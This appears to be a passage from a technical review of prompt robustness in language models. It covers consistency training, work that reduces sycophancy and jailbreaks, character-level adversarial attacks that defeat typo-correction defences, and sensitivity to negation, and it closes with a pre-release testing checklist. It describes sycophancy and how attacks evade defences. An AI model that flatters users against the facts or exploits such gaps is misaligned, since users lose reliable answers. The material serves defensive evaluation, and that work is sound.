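Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tried to resolve these conflicts. Suppose training on three wordings of a question would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4. The average change is only +0.33. One of Sadrieh's methods drops very small changes, then averages only those in the most common direction, which gives +2.5. This and a related method nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. The result applies to models trained with every weight free to change, which is expensive for large models.

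### Rewarding the same response

Consistency training rewards a model for responding in the same way to equivalent prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines its general aim as minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *τ*<sub>2</sub> are two versions of the prompt *x*, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model's output or some of its internal values, and *d* measures how much *f<sub>θ</sub>* differs between the two versions. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, and a model can be consistently wrong, so training also needs something to keep the answers right.

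If more than half of the wordings of a question lead to the same answer, Hejabi and colleagues train the model to give that answer for every wording. They also take the majority wording on which the model is most confident and move the probabilities for the other wordings towards it. They ignore questions without a majority answer. The method requires several wordings of each question, but not its correct answer.

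Over 11 classification datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 points. The gains also carried over to templates and datasets that weren't part of the training. But the average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| Judging whether a statement follows from a text (ANLI R1) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
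| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On tasks where the majority answer was usually right, training led the model to give the right answer for the other wordings too. On the last two tasks, the majority answer was unreliable, and the model became slightly more consistent but slightly worse.

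Earlier methods have a similar weakness. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one that penalises differences between output probabilities (PPCL) and one that brings the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together (CoIN). Both usually did no better than training on varied templates. PPCL made each of the two Llama models' outputs more consistent across equivalent prompts on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues also found that adding a consistency penalty to training on varied formats lowered accuracy and increased the spread.

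Researchers have also used consistency training to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt with a misleading addition as they would without it. One method trains the model to reproduce its own reply to the clean prompt, and the other trains its internal values to match those for the clean prompt. Both methods reduced sycophancy.

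The sycophancy test is relevant to answer quality because the correct answer stays the same when a user suggests a wrong option. Such a suggestion resembles CatAttack's question about 175. But Irpan and colleagues measured general ability only on unmodified MMLU questions, so their results don't show whether the training helps with typos, formats or paraphrases. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other attacks, such as examples that lead a model to adopt a persona, but not to ordinary edits.

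### Does a defence survive an attacker who knows about it?

A defence that works against known edits may fail once an attacker searches for edits that get past it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested this on text classifiers by using an attack called Charmer against two defences. One corrected typos, and the other grouped similar spellings so that the classifier treated them alike.

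The defences worked only if the attacker followed certain rules, such as never changing the first or last letter of a word. Without those rules, Charmer succeeded every time. Dropping one rule, apparently the one that allowed only lower-case English letters, raised its success rate against the second defence from 0.96% to 98.09%. The rules are meant to keep each word readable, but an attacker would have no reason to obey them, because a sentence can often keep its meaning when one word is hard to read.

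The evidence for current defences is weaker because it doesn't show how well they would hold up against someone trying to defeat them. Agrawal and colleagues searched for damaging edits, but they seem to have done so on the unprotected model and then added the defence. Someone who knew about the repair step could search for edits that survive it, probably real words instead of misspellings. Hejabi and colleagues state that they tested no adversarial edits, and Seleznyov and colleagues used random formats in their comparison.

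Voting has a weakness too. If a web page contains a misleading remark and the system rewords only the user's question, every version of the prompt will include that remark. The answers will then share the same errors, which a vote can't remove.

### When a small change should matter

A model that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore important ones. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character, as a typo might. A model trained to cope with missing or extra short words could also learn to overlook "not".

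Researchers noticed this problem before chat models existed. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) tested edits that should change the response, such as turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee" or "install" into "uninstall". If a model gives the same reply to both versions, the edit had no effect. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests a possible cause. If adding a negation hardly changes the internal values for a sentence, the part of the model that chooses the answer can't distinguish the two sentences.

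Consistency training could make the problem worse if it uses pairs of prompts that differ in meaning, because the model would learn to ignore a real difference. Some supposedly harmless edits change the meaning, including at least one of Kostić and colleagues' synonym edits.

Hejabi and colleagues partly checked for this. On the four datasets where the comparison made most sense, questions with different correct answers were at least as far apart in the model's internal values after training as before. This rules out a model that treats all questions alike, but the model could still miss a single "not". A better test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in a word that changes the correct answer.

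*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tests models with both harmless edits that should not change the answer and meaningful edits that should. Meaningful edits are harder to produce automatically because each one needs a new correct answer, so suitable test sets existed for only a few datasets. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) uses a test in which people edited each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing it, removing the negation, and changing what the negation applied to. The last edit could turn a correct "no" into "yes".

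### What to check before release

A company that deploys a model can run most of the useful checks on a few hundred of its own requests, with known correct answers:

- Run each unedited request as many times as it has edited versions, and count it as fragile only if it fails more often with the edits. The edits should resemble what users really type, including dictation errors and pasted text.
- Add a meaningful edit to each request, such as a "not", a different dose or a changed date, and check that the answer changes correctly.
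- Run any spelling corrector or repair step on clean requests full of drug names, surnames, product codes and numbers. Compare the text before and after as well as the final answers.
- Before paying for a vote, compare the majority's accuracy with the average accuracy of a single wording. If they are nearly equal, voting will make the answers steadier but not more often right.
- Read a sample of the failures to see whether the model was wrong or the software misread its reply. A clearer answer format may be all that is needed.
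- Test with the real proportions of each answer, especially when using calibration. A balanced test set would hide the failure that Seleznyov's team found.
- If anyone could gain from bad answers, search for harmful edits on the complete system with its defences switched on, and record how many attempts the search made.
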